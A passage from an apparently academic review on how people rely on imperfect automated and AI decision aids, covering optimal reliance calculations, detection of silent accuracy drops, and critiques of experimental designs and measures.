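A policy that switches from always following the aid in a disagreement to never following it is best only if all disagreements look alike to the analyst, and usually they don't. She may find half the questions easy and be right on 90 per cent of those, but only guess at the rest, which still makes her 70 per cent accurate overall. She should then compare the aid's reliability with her accuracy on each kind of question. She should follow a 95 per cent aid in every disagreement, but an 80 or 60 per cent aid only on the questions where she is guessing. Those questions account for 66 per cent of her disagreements with the 80 per cent aid and 54 per cent of those with the 60 per cent aid.

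This changes how we should judge an analyst who ignores a fall in the aid's accuracy from 95 to 80 per cent. If she keeps following the aid on every question, she scores 80 per cent, but she could have scored 85 by relying on her own judgement for the easy ones.

Signal detection theory treats confidence as a continuous scale, and the aid's answer should shift the person's criterion, or cutoff. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) give its ideal position in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, the supplement to their experiment *Leaving money on the table*:

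*c*\* = ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / *d′*

Here *p* is the probability that a target is present given the aid's answer, and *d′* is the person's unaided sensitivity, which is about 1.05 for someone who is 70 per cent accurate. If half the items contain targets, her ideal cutoff moves by 2.81 units after an answer from a 95 per cent accurate aid. Using that cutoff, she would adopt the aid's answer on nearly all trials where they disagree, and her accuracy would be 95 per cent. With an 80 per cent accurate aid, the cutoff moves by 1.32 units, she would adopt the aid's answer on 82 per cent of those trials, and her accuracy would be 82 per cent. With a 60 per cent accurate aid, the corresponding figures are 0.39 units, 28 per cent and 71 per cent.

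With an 80 per cent aid, the ideal rate of 82 per cent happens to be almost what matching would produce. But an ideal analyst concedes the disagreements in which her own evidence is weak and reaches nearly 82 per cent accuracy, while one who concedes at random reaches 78 per cent.

Guo and colleagues separate these two sources of error by measuring both in lost payoff. They calculate the score an ideal decision-maker would get if she had to follow the aid exactly as often as the real person does. The gap between that score and the best possible score is reliance loss, which comes from following the aid too often or too rarely. The gap between that score and the person's actual score is discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. An analyst who follows the 80 per cent aid on a random 82 per cent of disagreements has no reliance loss, so her entire 3.5-point shortfall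 is discrimination loss.

Measuring the loss in accuracy also helps avoid overreacting to harmless errors in reliance. Suppose the aid is 72 per cent accurate, the analyst is 70 per cent accurate, and she cannot tell which questions she gets wrong. She would do best to follow the aid 100 per cent of the time. If she never follows it, her reliance is as far from the best rate as possible, but she loses only two percentage points of accuracy.

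An aid may also report its own confidence. An aid that is 80 per cent reliable overall might be right on 95 per cent of the answers it marks as confident and 65 per cent of the others, with equal numbers of each. An analyst who is 70 per cent accurate on both kinds should follow only the confident answers, which make up 42 per cent of disagreements. To do this, she must know how accurate the aid is at each level of confidence. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants predicted whether an AI would be correct, and different groups saw confidence ratings that were accurate, too high, too low or reversed, so that high confidence went with errors. Participants in all four groups learned from experience what the ratings meant. They did not have to decide whether to adopt an answer, so the experiment does not show how this learning affects reliance.

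### Unequal costs and the option to check

The calculations so far treat all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that missing an attack is twice as bad as a false warning, and that half the questions concern real attacks. When the analyst disagrees with the aid, she should adopt a warning if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right, but a reassurance only if it has more than a two-in-three chance. With a 95 per cent aid she should adopt both, and with an 80 or 60 per cent aid only the warnings. The best rate at which to adopt the aid's answer in these disagreements now drops from 100 per cent to 50 when the aid's reliability falls below about 82 per cent, and from 50 to zero below about 54. If the relative harm of the two errors varies from question to question, the rate changes in many small steps instead.

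The analyst can often check the answer too. Suppose that checking reveals the right answer, and that the effort it takes is equally likely to be worth any amount from nothing to half the value of a correct answer. She should check whenever that effort, as a fraction of the value of a correct answer, is less than her chance of being wrong without checking. When she and the aid disagree, that chance is 11 per cent with the 95 per cent accurate aid, 37 per cent with the 80 per cent aid and 39 per cent with the 60 per cent aid. So she should check about a fifth of disagreements with the most accurate aid and about three-quarters with each of the others.

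The best rates differ a good deal between these situations, although the analyst is 70 per cent accurate in all of them.

| Her situation | Best rate with 95% aid | With 80% aid | With 60% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions look alike | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Half the questions are easy for her | 100% | 66% | 54% |
| Her confidence varies continuously | 100% | 82% | 28% |
| A miss is twice as bad as a false warning | 100% | 50% | 50% |
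| She can check, at varying cost (rate of following unchecked) | 78% | 26% | 0% |

To apply the standards of amount or level, an experimenter has to know which row describes the participants. Direction is a safer standard because the best rate doesn't rise in any of the five rows as the aid gets worse. But the best rate can stay flat over part of the range, and an experimenter who compares two accuracy levels on the same flat stretch can't distinguish an analyst who responds sensibly to the aid's accuracy from one who doesn't notice it.

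Schuler developed an optimal strategy for people who can check an alarm before acting on it. He tested it with 125 participants, who looked for threats in photographs while doing a tracking task. They were split into five groups of 25, each with a different combination of accuracy for the system's alarms and its silences. Participants received feedback after every trial, and their behaviour moved towards the strategy as they gained experience. Schuler cautions that the strategy still needs empirical validation.

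### How far people fall short

*Leaving money on the table* compared 127 people against the ideal cutoffs given above. They did a signal detection task with and without an aid, and the researchers varied the task's difficulty and the aid's reliability between participants. Aided performance was below the optimum in every condition. It fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions in which people have most to gain from advice.

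Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues attribute this to people not increasing their dependence enough as the aid improves or the task gets harder. For example, someone who is 70 per cent accurate alone might move her cutoff as if every aid were 70 per cent reliable.

| Aid's reliability | Her accuracy | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88% | 95% |
| 80% | 80% | 82% |
| 60% | 70% | 71% |

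Her fixed habit does her little harm until the aid becomes very good. Schuler describes the same pattern in an earlier experiment by Bartlett and McCarley, where people used less reliable aids more efficiently than highly reliable ones. High efficiency with a poor aid is therefore weak evidence of good judgment, because an aid that adds almost nothing offers little benefit to miss.

The benchmark in *Leaving money on the table* assumes that misses and false alarms are equally bad. A participant who thought misses were worse would set her cutoffs differently and count as inefficient. Each participant used an aid of only one reliability, so the experiment compares different people's responses to different aids and does not show what one person does when her aid's reliability changes.

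Merritt, Lee and colleagues (*Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, 2015) asked whether people perform better when their views of an aid more closely follow changes in its accuracy. They separately measured how much participants adjusted their perception of the aid's reliability and their trust in it as its accuracy changed. According to the summary in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, neither adjustment significantly predicted how well people did the task or spotted the aid's failures.

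The best-response calculation suggests one reason. The aid's reliability moved in steps between 80 and 95 per cent. For anyone who is less than 80 per cent accurate alone and cannot tell which of her answers are weak, the best policy is the same at all of those levels, so a more accurate opinion of the aid would not improve her reliance on it. A link might appear in an experiment with some reliability levels above the participants' own accuracy and some below it. Someone may also revise her opinion of an aid correctly and then fail to act on it.

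*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* tested reliability levels above and below most people's own ability. In its first experiment, 36 Taiwanese university students sorted shapes into circles and ellipses alone, with an aid that was right 82 per cent of the time, and with one that was right 50 per cent of the time. Each aid had its own on-screen avatar and its own hour-long session, and students received feedback after each trial. The researchers measured efficiency with a ratio based on the full spread of response times, where a value of 1 means that advice neither speeds up nor slows down decisions. Even when the advice was correct, the ratio was generally about 1. In a second experiment, which presented the aids in random order, performance depended less on an aid's reliability and more on whether the particular suggestion was correct. Participants probably found it harder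 to learn how reliable each aid was when the aids kept changing.

The researchers excluded four of the 36 students as not engaged because they were wrong on more than half of the difficult trials on which the better aid gave bad advice. But a student who was right on fewer than 82 per cent of the difficult shapes, and could not tell which ones she had misjudged, would have done best to follow that aid every time, which would have made her wrong on all of those trials. Using such a rule to remove careless participants may also remove some of the most rational ones.

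### The 70 per cent threshold

Researchers often cite a reliability of about 70 per cent as the point below which an aid is not worth using. The figure comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, who pooled experiments to find the reliability above which the benefits of imperfect automation outweigh the harm from its errors. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* gives a range of 70 to 75 per cent.

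The best-response calculation gives no reason to expect one threshold for everyone. An analyst who is right 55 per cent of the time gains from a 65 per cent aid, and one who is right 90 per cent of the time should overrule an 80 per cent aid unless she can tell which of her own answers are weak. Even an aid less accurate than its user can help a little, as the 60 per cent aid did in the continuous case. A threshold near 70 per cent describes the tasks and people in the experiments Wickens and Dixon reviewed, and many of those people had a second task competing for their attention.

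Schuler's own meta-analysis produced a similar number for a different measure. He searched for experiments published between 1996 and mid-2021 in which people used an imperfect detection aid while doing another task, and found 22 that reported enough data. For each percentage-point increase in the chance that an alarm was correct, people acted on alarms without checking about 0.74 points more often. The figure for silences was 0.89, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People also checked less as accuracy rose. Following without checking became more common than checking when the chance of being correct reached about 70 per cent for alarms and 60 per cent for silences.

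The upward slopes are good evidence that reliance usually moves in the right direction, but they cannot show whether it moves by the right amount. Although perfect matching would give a slope of 1, a slope of 0.74 does not show that people respond 26 per cent too weakly.

Schuler takes the closeness of the crossing points to Wickens and Dixon's 2007 threshold as a sign that people choose sensibly when to check. This reading is generous, because the crossing points are where two average behaviours are equally common, whereas the threshold concerns performance. Only three of the articles reported how often people checked alarms, and only two reported how often they checked when there was no alarm, so a few more experiments could move the crossing points.

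### Averages and individuals

Schuler's slopes describe groups, and a group's average reliance can change gradually even if each analyst switches abruptly from always following the aid to never following it. Suppose analysts' unaided accuracies are spread evenly between 55 and 95 per cent, and the questions all look alike, so each analyst's best policy is to follow the aid always if it is more accurate than they are and never if it is less accurate. If they all do this, everyone follows a 95 per cent accurate aid, three-quarters follow an 85 per cent aid, half follow a 75 per cent aid, and a quarter follow a 65 per cent aid.

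Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, found something similar in 41 university students who did the same kind of joystick and drone-photograph task as in Du and colleagues' experiment. The aid was right on 80 of the 100 trials. Its alarms were right 70 per cent of the time and its silences 84 per cent. The researchers did not tell the students these figures, but the students received performance feedback after every trial and could earn a bonus of up to $5.

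Over the session, the average rate of acting on alarms without checking rose from 29 to 54 per cent, and the average rate of accepting silences without checking rose from 44 to 65 per cent. Both averages moved towards the aid's actual accuracy, but most students were not matching their own rates to it. In the last quarter of the session, 31 of the 41 students acted on either more than 90 per cent or fewer than 10 per cent of alarms without checking, split almost evenly between the two. For silences, 20 students almost always accepted them without checking and six almost never did.

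A quarter of the session contained only seven or eight alarms on average, so "more than 90 per cent" means all of them. Chance alone cannot explain the result. If every student had acted on each alarm with the same 54 per cent probability, fewer than one of the 41 would be expected to act on all of them or none. The students at the low end had not necessarily dismissed the aid, since that group would include anyone who looked at the photographs after every alarm as well as anyone who ignored every alarm.

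Students could reasonably have settled on either extreme, because checking took time away from the joystick task and people differ in how well they can do both. Whether those who acted on every alarm were right to do so depends on their own scores, not on the group average of 54 per cent.

Schuler describes further evidence of all-or-nothing strategies in the chemical-plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues. When participants could not check the alarms, most of them followed or ignored at least 90 per cent. They consistently ignored alarms only when half or fewer were correct, which is roughly when ignoring them becomes the best policy if false alarms and misses are equally bad. These extremes were much rarer when participants could check. Schuler points out that session totals can also hide extreme strategies. Someone who follows every alarm for the first tenth of a session and ignores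 every one afterwards could count as having a mixed strategy.

Researchers can avoid these mistakes by plotting each person's rate at each accuracy level before averaging. In a within-subject design, they can then see whether a falling average comes from many people adjusting a little or from a few who have stopped using the aid. The second pattern is more worrying for an agency, because analysts who never consult the aid again will not find out if its accuracy recovers.

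### Why one accuracy level is not enough

An experiment can show that advice influences people without showing that their reliance tracks its reliability. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 online participants to judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from an AI for some participants and from humans for others. The guidance was right for exactly half the faces. Participants were told only that it might be useful, and they received feedback on three practice trials but not on the main task.

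On average, participants agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct pieces of guidance and 17.3 of the 40 incorrect ones, a gap of 13. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was useful. But a gap of about that size would appear even if everyone had ignored the guidance. In an earlier study, people who judged such faces without help were right 67 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, someone who ignored the guidance would agree with about 26.8 correct pieces and 13.2 incorrect ones, a gap of 13.6.

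Both observed figures are about four faces higher than they would be for someone who ignored the guidance, so it influenced some answers. Whether participants were better at picking out the good guidance depends heavily on how they would have scored without it. If that baseline was 67 per cent, they adopted about 27 per cent of the correct guidance they would otherwise have disagreed with, and 15 per cent of the incorrect. But the faces in this experiment averaged about 72 per cent in the earlier study. With that baseline, the estimates become 13 and 21 per cent, and participants seem to have been more likely to adopt incorrect guidance than correct guidance. Recording participants' answers before they saw the guidance would have settled the question.

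Participants' own reports were a poor measure of their reliance. Those who said they always used the guidance agreed with it on only about 50 of the 80 faces.

The guidance was right half the time for both real and synthetic faces, so it carried no information and the best policy was to ignore it. The experiment can therefore address the level of reliance only at this one accuracy, where it suggests that people relied on the guidance somewhat too much. It cannot show the direction or amount of any change in reliance as accuracy varies. If the guidance had been right 90 per cent of the time, participants might have followed it far more often, or exactly as often. In the second case, they would have been responding to the presence of advice and not to its quality. The researchers would need to test at least one more accuracy level to tell these possibilities apart, preferably one well above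 the 67 to 72 per cent that people manage alone, so that the best policy differs between the two levels.

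## Noticing a drop in accuracy

When the aid's accuracy falls and nobody tells the analyst (a silent drop), she can respond only if she sees evidence of it. A few extra errors can look like chance for a long time. Before concluding that participants missed a drop, an experimenter should work out whether anyone could have noticed it in the trials available.

### How much evidence a drop leaves

The calculation is simplest for an analyst who learns the correct answer after every question. She knows that her aid used to be right 90 per cent of the time, and she has only to decide whether it is still at 90 or has fallen to 80. An 80 per cent aid makes errors twice as often as a 90 per cent one, so each error doubles the odds that the aid has got worse. It gives correct answers slightly less often, so each correct answer multiplies the odds by 80/90, or about 0.89, and six correct answers roughly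 cancel one error.

Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, which shows how fast the evidence builds up on average. If the aid's accuracy was *p* and is now *q*, the average gain per trial is

*D* = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)]

For a fall from 90 to 80 per cent, *D* is 0.0444. Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to ln 20, or 2.996, so the analyst needs about 2.996/0.0444 = 67 trials. If the aid has fallen to 60 per cent, each error quadruples the odds. *D* is then 0.311, and she needs about 10 trials. The table gives the expected number of trials for other drops.

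| Accuracy before | Falls by 5 points | Falls by 10 points | Falls by 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 245 | 67 | 10 |
| 75% | 468 | 121 | 15 |

Halving the size of a small drop in accuracy roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it. A drop of a given size is also harder to detect in a less accurate aid. Ten extra errors per hundred trials double the number of errors from an aid that was 90 per cent accurate, but increase the number from a 75 per cent accurate aid by only 40 per cent.

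These figures are averages, and observers' results vary widely by chance. After 67 trials with an aid whose accuracy has fallen to 80 per cent, only about half of observers would have evidence of 20 to 1 for the drop. Nearly one in five would have seen ten errors or fewer, which leaves the odds almost even. Waiting for 20 to 1 does limit false alarms, because if the aid has not changed, the chance that the evidence will ever reach that level is at most one in 20, however long an observer watches.

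Real participants need more trials than this to notice a drop because they know less. A participant who has learned an aid's original accuracy from 60 randomly drawn trials has an estimate with a standard error of about 4 percentage points if the true figure is 90 per cent, and nearly 6 if it is 75. She also doesn't know when accuracy might drop or by how much. An analyst who seldom learns the right answer has much less information about the aid's accuracy.

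Even strong evidence may also fail to justify believing in a drop if a drop was unlikely to begin with. If an analyst thinks there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that her aid has deteriorated, evidence that is 20 times more likely if it has than if it hasn't raises that chance to only 17 per cent. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* makes the general point that such judgments should combine the signals people see with what they know about the system producing them. An analyst who doesn't infer a drop from a run of errors by an aid with a long good record may therefore be reasoning well.

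### People told to watch for a decline

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, estimated how large a loss of accuracy has to be before people report it. They reanalysed an experiment that three of them first described in *Can humans timely and accurately perceive silent failures in automated decision aids?* (2026). The 60 participants, whose occupations the reanalysis does not give, inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid.

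Each participant completed 12 scenarios. Each scenario began with a training phase, usually of 60 trials, in which participants learned from experience how reliable the aid was. The aid's starting reliability was 75 or 90 per cent. In the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked the aid's individual outputs and watched for a lasting decline in reliability. They pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that one had occurred.

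The first paper found that people reported larger losses sooner and more accurately, and that a higher starting reliability made them slower but more accurate. For the reanalysis, Tan and colleagues asked whether each participant had pressed the button by trial 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100. They then fitted a curve relating the size of the loss to the probability of a report. By trial 100, the log-odds of a report were

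−0.788 + 0.312 × loss, starting from 75 per cent

−2.359 + 0.514 × loss, starting from 90 per cent

where the loss is in percentage points. The probability of a report reaches 50 per cent when the log-odds are zero, which happens at a loss of 2.5 points from 75 per cent and 4.6 points from 90. Setting the loss to zero gives the probability of a false report. That is 1/(1 + e^0.788), or 31 per cent, for the aid that started at 75 per cent, and 9 per cent for the one that started at 90.

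| Starting reliability | Reports with no loss | With a 5-point loss | With a 10-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 31% | 68% | 91% |
| 90% | 9% | 55% | 94% |

These probabilities are for a participant in the middle of the range of readiness to press the button. Participants' readiness varied widely, and averaging over the whole fitted range gives false-report rates of about 38 and 18 per cent.

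Tan and colleagues suggest that a good early record makes people more cautious about declaring a failure, so they attribute the first errors to chance. The false reports fit that explanation, but they also change what the two thresholds mean. When the aid had started at 75 per cent, participants pressed the button after a smaller drop in accuracy, partly because they were more willing to press it even when nothing had changed.

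*Detecting Unidentified Changes*, a paper on visual perception, deals with the same problem of observers who say they noticed a change when they had not. A simple correction assumes that people either notice a change or guess. If *y* is the share who report a real change and *g* is the share who report one when nothing has changed, then

share who noticed = (*y* − *g*)/(1 − *g*)

For a 5-point loss, the corrected figures are nearly the same, at 54 per cent from a start of 75 and 51 per cent from a start of 90. For a 10-point loss, they are 87 and 94 per cent, so people did somewhat better with the aid that started at 90. The evidence calculation also predicts this advantage, because a 10-point loss is easier to detect from a start of 90.

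Participants seem to have missed the smaller losses more because the evidence was limited than because they weren't paying attention. Suppose the errors came at random, and someone who knew the starting reliability counted every error over the 100 trials. If she accepted the same rate of false reports as the typical participant, she would report about 73 per cent of 5-point losses from 75 and 57 per cent of those from 90. The fitted figures for participants are not much lower, at 68 and 55 per cent.

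The thresholds for early trials are less trustworthy. At trial 20, the model estimates them as drops of 18.2 points from 75 per cent accuracy and 15.7 points from 90 per cent, but no participant experienced a drop of more than 10 points. These estimates are extrapolations and do not show how people would react to a sudden drop of that size. The model also does not account for whether the aid's errors were false alarms or misses, although the experiment varied this.

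Participants were told to look for a decline and had a button for reporting it, and the aid did get worse in eight of the 12 scenarios. An analyst concentrating on the question in front of her would probably take longer to notice the same loss. Even people asked to look for changes detect them imperfectly. In *The Sense of Confidence during Probabilistic Learning*, people watched sequences whose hidden probabilities sometimes jumped, and they reported jumps only 23 percentage points more often when there had been one than when there hadn't.

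### Deciding too soon

In the inspection task, the experimenters chose how long people watched. When people choose for themselves, they may stop well before they have enough evidence. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024) asked 20 students at the University of Central Florida to watch a robot arm in virtual reality sort coloured objects into two coloured bins. Participants could see where each object went, and each sort took four seconds.

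The robot began each trial at 25, 50 or 75 per cent accuracy, and participants had to learn this by watching it. When a participant pressed a button to show that she understood how reliable it was, its accuracy either stayed the same or changed to one of the other two levels. She pressed a trigger when she noticed a change and again when she felt confident about the new level. Then she reported whether reliability had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

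Participants reached their conclusions after a median of five to seven sorts. They were right in 67 per cent of trials with a 50-point change and 48 per cent of those with a 25-point change. When the robot had stayed the same, they wrongly reported a change in almost two-thirds of trials and were right in 36 per cent, barely better than the third expected from choosing at random among the three answers.

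Participants had seen about enough sorts to judge the larger drop, but not the smaller one. For a fall from 75 to 25 per cent, an observer who knew both rates would need five or six sorts on average to reach odds of 20 to 1. Participants watched about that many and were right 70 per cent of the time. For a fall from 75 to 50 per cent, the same observer would need about 21 sorts, but participants stopped after a median of seven and were right 54 per cent of the time.

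Furuya and colleagues compare participants with someone who counts successes. A person who reported a rise after at least four successes in six sorts would catch 83 per cent of the rises in the robot's reliability from 50 to 75 per cent, whereas participants caught half. The comparison is too harsh because a robot that stayed at 50 per cent would also manage at least four successes in six about 34 per cent of the time, so the counting rule would produce many false reports.

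People who watched longer tended to be right more often, perhaps because the extra evidence helped them or because more careful people both watched longer and judged better. Participants also had 37 trials to complete in about an hour, which gave them a reason to hurry. Still, the experiment shows that people who are given enough trials won't necessarily use them.

### From missing a drop to relying badly

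If people keep following an aid after failing to notice that it has got worse, it is tempting to conclude that they rely on it too much. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The aid's accuracy fell.
2. The participant saw enough evidence to tell that it had fallen.
3. She did not register the fall.
4. She did not rely on the aid less.
5. She would have done better by relying on it less.

If the aid's errors are drawn at random, some participants may see as many correct answers after a planned drop in accuracy as before it. Fixing the number of errors each participant sees before and after the drop prevents this.

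It is harder to determine whether participants had enough evidence to notice the drop. The figure of 67 trials for a fall from 90 to 80 per cent applies to an observer who knows both rates, and no participant does. Experimenters can allow for this by using a large drop and many more trials than the minimum. They can also calculate what an ideal observer would have concluded from the outcomes each participant saw, starting with no more information than the participant had.

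People may also never look at evidence they could easily check. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 online participants in the US and UK to answer questions about short YouTube videos. Some had no AI, some had a helpful assistant, and others had an assistant that was helpful for two rounds but gave plausible false answers in the third, without warning. Participants could check any answer by watching the relevant part of the video.

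In that last round, people using the deceptive assistant answered 45 per cent of the questions about shorter videos, and 60 per cent of those about longer ones, without watching the relevant part. Only about 20 per cent of the answers they gave without watching were right. When they did watch it, their accuracy was 9 percentage points below that of people with no AI for shorter videos and 5 points below for longer ones. Average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 in every group, whether or not the assistant was deceptive.

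The people who skipped the video never saw the evidence of a drop, so it would be unfair to say they ignored it. They may still have been wrong not to look. That depends on how the effort of watching the video compares with the risk of a wrong answer, given how well the assistant had seemed to do in the first two rounds. An experimenter should therefore record what each participant checked, and treat failing to look separately from failing to draw a conclusion from the evidence.

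A participant who does not mention the fall in accuracy may still have registered it, though experimenters often assume she did not. She may have seen the extra errors and blamed harder questions, or suspected the aid but thought it was not her place to say so. She may also have noticed only partly. If she lowers her estimate of the aid's accuracy from 90 to 84 per cent after the true figure falls to 70, she has responded to the errors but may not think that anything has changed. Experimenters can reduce this uncertainty by measuring awareness in more than one way and asking the same questions of participants whose aid stayed the same.

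Researchers can also conclude too readily that reliance did not fall. In the earlier example of 20 analysts who each used an aid at two levels of accuracy, the standard error of the change in their reliance was 3.5 percentage points, so a measured change of zero would be compatible with a true fall of about 7 points. The average can also stay level because some people follow the aid less and others follow it more. Reporting the range of changes consistent with the data, along with each person's change, guards against both problems. It also helps to measure how often people check the aid, since they may check its advice more often but still accept the same share of it.

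Relying less on the aid after the drop would not have been better if the best response to both levels of accuracy is the same. This is the case for an analyst who is less accurate than the aid even after the drop and cannot tell which of her own answers are weak. Reliance may also have been too low before the drop, particularly if the aid was very reliable, as Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues found. Suppose an analyst should follow an aid on nearly all disagreements when it is 95 per cent accurate and on 82 per cent of them when it is 80 per cent accurate. If she follows it on 80 per cent throughout, she relies on it too little before the drop and about the right amount afterwards, even if she never notices the drop.

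A general reluctance to follow the aid also causes errors. Liu reanalysed an experiment in which 244 participants each made 24 judgments about art, five of them with misleading advice. Those who did best on these five tended to do worse on the 19 where the advice was correct. An experimenter who looked only at the bad advice would have rated these participants highly and missed their tendency to reject good advice.

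The experimenter can meet these objections by making the aid clearly less accurate than its users after the drop. The chess experiment that Liu reanalysed comes close, because the quality of the AI's advice fell from 80 to 20 per cent after the twentieth of 30 trials. An observer who knew both rates and learned every outcome would need only about four trials to have evidence of 20 to 1 that the quality had fallen. Players chose a good move in 70 per cent of the ten trials before the change, 21 per cent of the next five and 33 per cent of the last five. Their first answers, given before they saw the advice, showed no comparable decline.

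Players would almost certainly have done better by following the advice less in those last ten trials. Liu analyzed their performance but not their awareness, so the analysis can't show whether they failed to notice that the advice had become bad, or noticed and were slow to act on it.

Even if all five premises are true, missing the drop may not be why the participant relied too much on the aid. She might have relied on it just as much if she had known. Experimenters can test this by telling a second group about the drop when it happens. If the informed group relies on the aid less and the uninformed group does not, knowing about the drop makes a difference. If neither group changes, better detection would not have helped.

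### Noticing and adjusting are different

A participant may notice a drop in accuracy or miss it, and in either case she may rely on the aid less or as much as before.

| | Relies on the aid less | Relies on it as before |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the drop | Doubts the aid and overrules it more often | Thinks the aid is still worth following, or has no time to do without it |
| Did not notice | Rejects more advice because more of it looks wrong | Treats the aid as if it were as good as ever |

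People can adjust their reliance without noticing a drop in accuracy if they judge each recommendation on its merits, as the online workers in Holland and colleagues' experiment may have done. This gives them some protection from an unannounced drop, but only against errors they can recognise.

People can also notice a drop without relying on the aid less. In the ship experiments, Hutchinson and colleagues found that perceived reliability and acceptance of advice can diverge. An analyst may know that her aid has got worse but keep relying on it because she has too many reports to read or believes the fault is temporary.

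Better self-knowledge may likewise leave behaviour unchanged. In an experiment on logical reasoning with 249 online participants, which Liu also reanalysed, a tutorial helped people who had misjudged their own performance to assess it more accurately. It did not noticeably improve participants' accuracy when the AI's advice was wrong. Although the tutorial addressed people's views of themselves rather than of the aid, the result suggests that better judgment does not necessarily lead to better reliance.

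An adjustment in reliance may also be short-lived. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing AI agents whose work sometimes contained a defect that nothing drew attention to. When such a defect came immediately after an obvious failure, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they resolved it in only one of 11. Those 11 cases came from just six participants, so the result is only suggestive. The study also concerned individual defects, not a sustained fall in accuracy. Still, the result is a reason to keep measuring reliance for some time after people notice a drop.

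Group totals cannot show whether the analysts who noticed a drop in accuracy are the same ones who relied on the aid less. If 20 of 40 analysts report a drop and 20 of 40 rely on the aid less, these could be the same 20 people or 20 others. Experimenters therefore need to record awareness and reliance for each person. They also need a group whose aid stays equally accurate throughout, because some people will report a drop that never happened.

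### Ways of asking

Asking people during the task whether the aid's accuracy has dropped can make them look for a drop, but waiting until the end gives them time to forget whether they noticed one. No single way of asking avoids both problems, so the choice depends on what the experimenter most needs to know.

A live button, like the one in the smartphone inspection task, records when each participant decides that the aid has got worse. Because the button is there throughout the session, participants also know that the aid might get worse. They may therefore check its answers more carefully than they would at work, and press the button after an unlucky run of errors. Experimenters can estimate how often people report a false drop by including sessions without one, as Tan and colleagues did. These sessions do not remove the extra vigilance, because participants in every session are told to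 watch for a drop.

A button that participants can press only once also can't record a change of mind. If a participant presses it after three early errors and then decides that accuracy hasn't dropped, she still counts as having noticed a drop for the rest of the session. Letting participants withdraw a report would show whether their suspicion lasted.

Asking participants for periodic estimates of the aid's reliability is less likely to suggest to them that it has changed, because they can give the same kind of answer either way. *Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions* (2025) describes an experiment in which 34 people judged whether photographs of faces were real, then saw an AI's classification. After every 28 trials, they rated the AI's reliability from 0 to 100. Ratings this far apart leave people mostly free to concentrate on the task,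 but give little information about when they notice a change. In the 28 trials after a fall in accuracy from 90 to 60 per cent, an observer who saw every outcome could gather almost three times the evidence needed to detect it.

Asking analysts about their trust more often shows more precisely when they notice a drop in accuracy, but it also draws more attention to the aid and picks up reactions to the latest result. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants tried to recognise images with help from an automated aid and rated their trust in it after each of 40 trials. An aid's error lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong. A low rating just after an error may therefore reflect annoyance at a bad outcome, so the experimenter should look for lower trust across several ratings before concluding that someone has noticed a drop.

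The design of the slider can produce sudden steps in someone's estimates that look like the moment they noticed a drop in accuracy. In *Further perceptions of probability*, Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024) asked people to estimate a hidden probability that could change, and found that such steps also depend on what people know about the task beforehand.

The experimenter also needs a rule for deciding how far a person's estimate must fall to count as noticing. Counting any fall would include people who are tired or inconsistent. One solution is to base the cutoff on the group whose aid stayed the same. If only 5 per cent of that group lowered their estimates by more than 15 points, a fall of more than 15 points by someone in the other group is reasonable evidence that they noticed. This rule will miss people who noticed but lowered their estimates only slightly, so the experimenter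 should fix the cutoff before seeing the results.

Asking questions at the end avoids disturbing the session. However, participants may have forgotten the drop by then, especially if the aid recovered before the session ended, and the wording of a question can suggest an answer. For example, "Did you notice the aid getting worse?" implies that it did. It is better to ask first whether anything about the session changed, then whether anything about the aid changed, and only then about its accuracy. Participants should not be able to revise earlier answers.

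The correction for guessing works here too. If 60 per cent of people whose aid got worse say they noticed a drop, but so do 30 per cent of those whose aid stayed the same, the corrected figure is (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or 43 per cent. Asking when the drop occurred is another check, since people who really noticed it should usually place it after the change.

Confidence ratings are a poor substitute for any of these questions. Møller and colleagues' participants rated how sure they were of each answer, and their ratings stayed high when the assistant began to deceive them. This suggests that few of them suspected the deception, but someone can know that the assistant has become useless and still be sure of an answer she has checked herself.

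Experimenters can measure how much the questions alter behaviour by dividing participants into three groups that experience the same drop in accuracy. One group has a live button, one gives periodic estimates, and one hears nothing about the aid's accuracy until the end. Suppose reliance falls by 12 percentage points in the group with the button and by 4 in the group that hears nothing. The button and the instruction to watch then caused most of the first group's adjustment, and the 4-point fall is the better guide to what analysts would do without a warning.

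## Learning about the aid without outcome feedback

An analyst who asks an aid about a hostile state's intentions may wait years to learn whether it was right, or may never learn. In many of the experiments described so far, participants saw the correct answer seconds after each decision. Those experiments show how well people can learn about an aid when they get immediate feedback, which analysts rarely get.

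An analyst who doesn't learn the correct answers still has some clues that her aid has become less accurate. The aid may disagree with her more often, contradict itself or a report she trusts, or make claims she finds implausible. It may also express less confidence, although an aid that is drawing on forged reports could express as much as before. Disagreement is the easiest of these clues to count, so we can work out how much an analyst can learn from it.

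### What disagreement reveals

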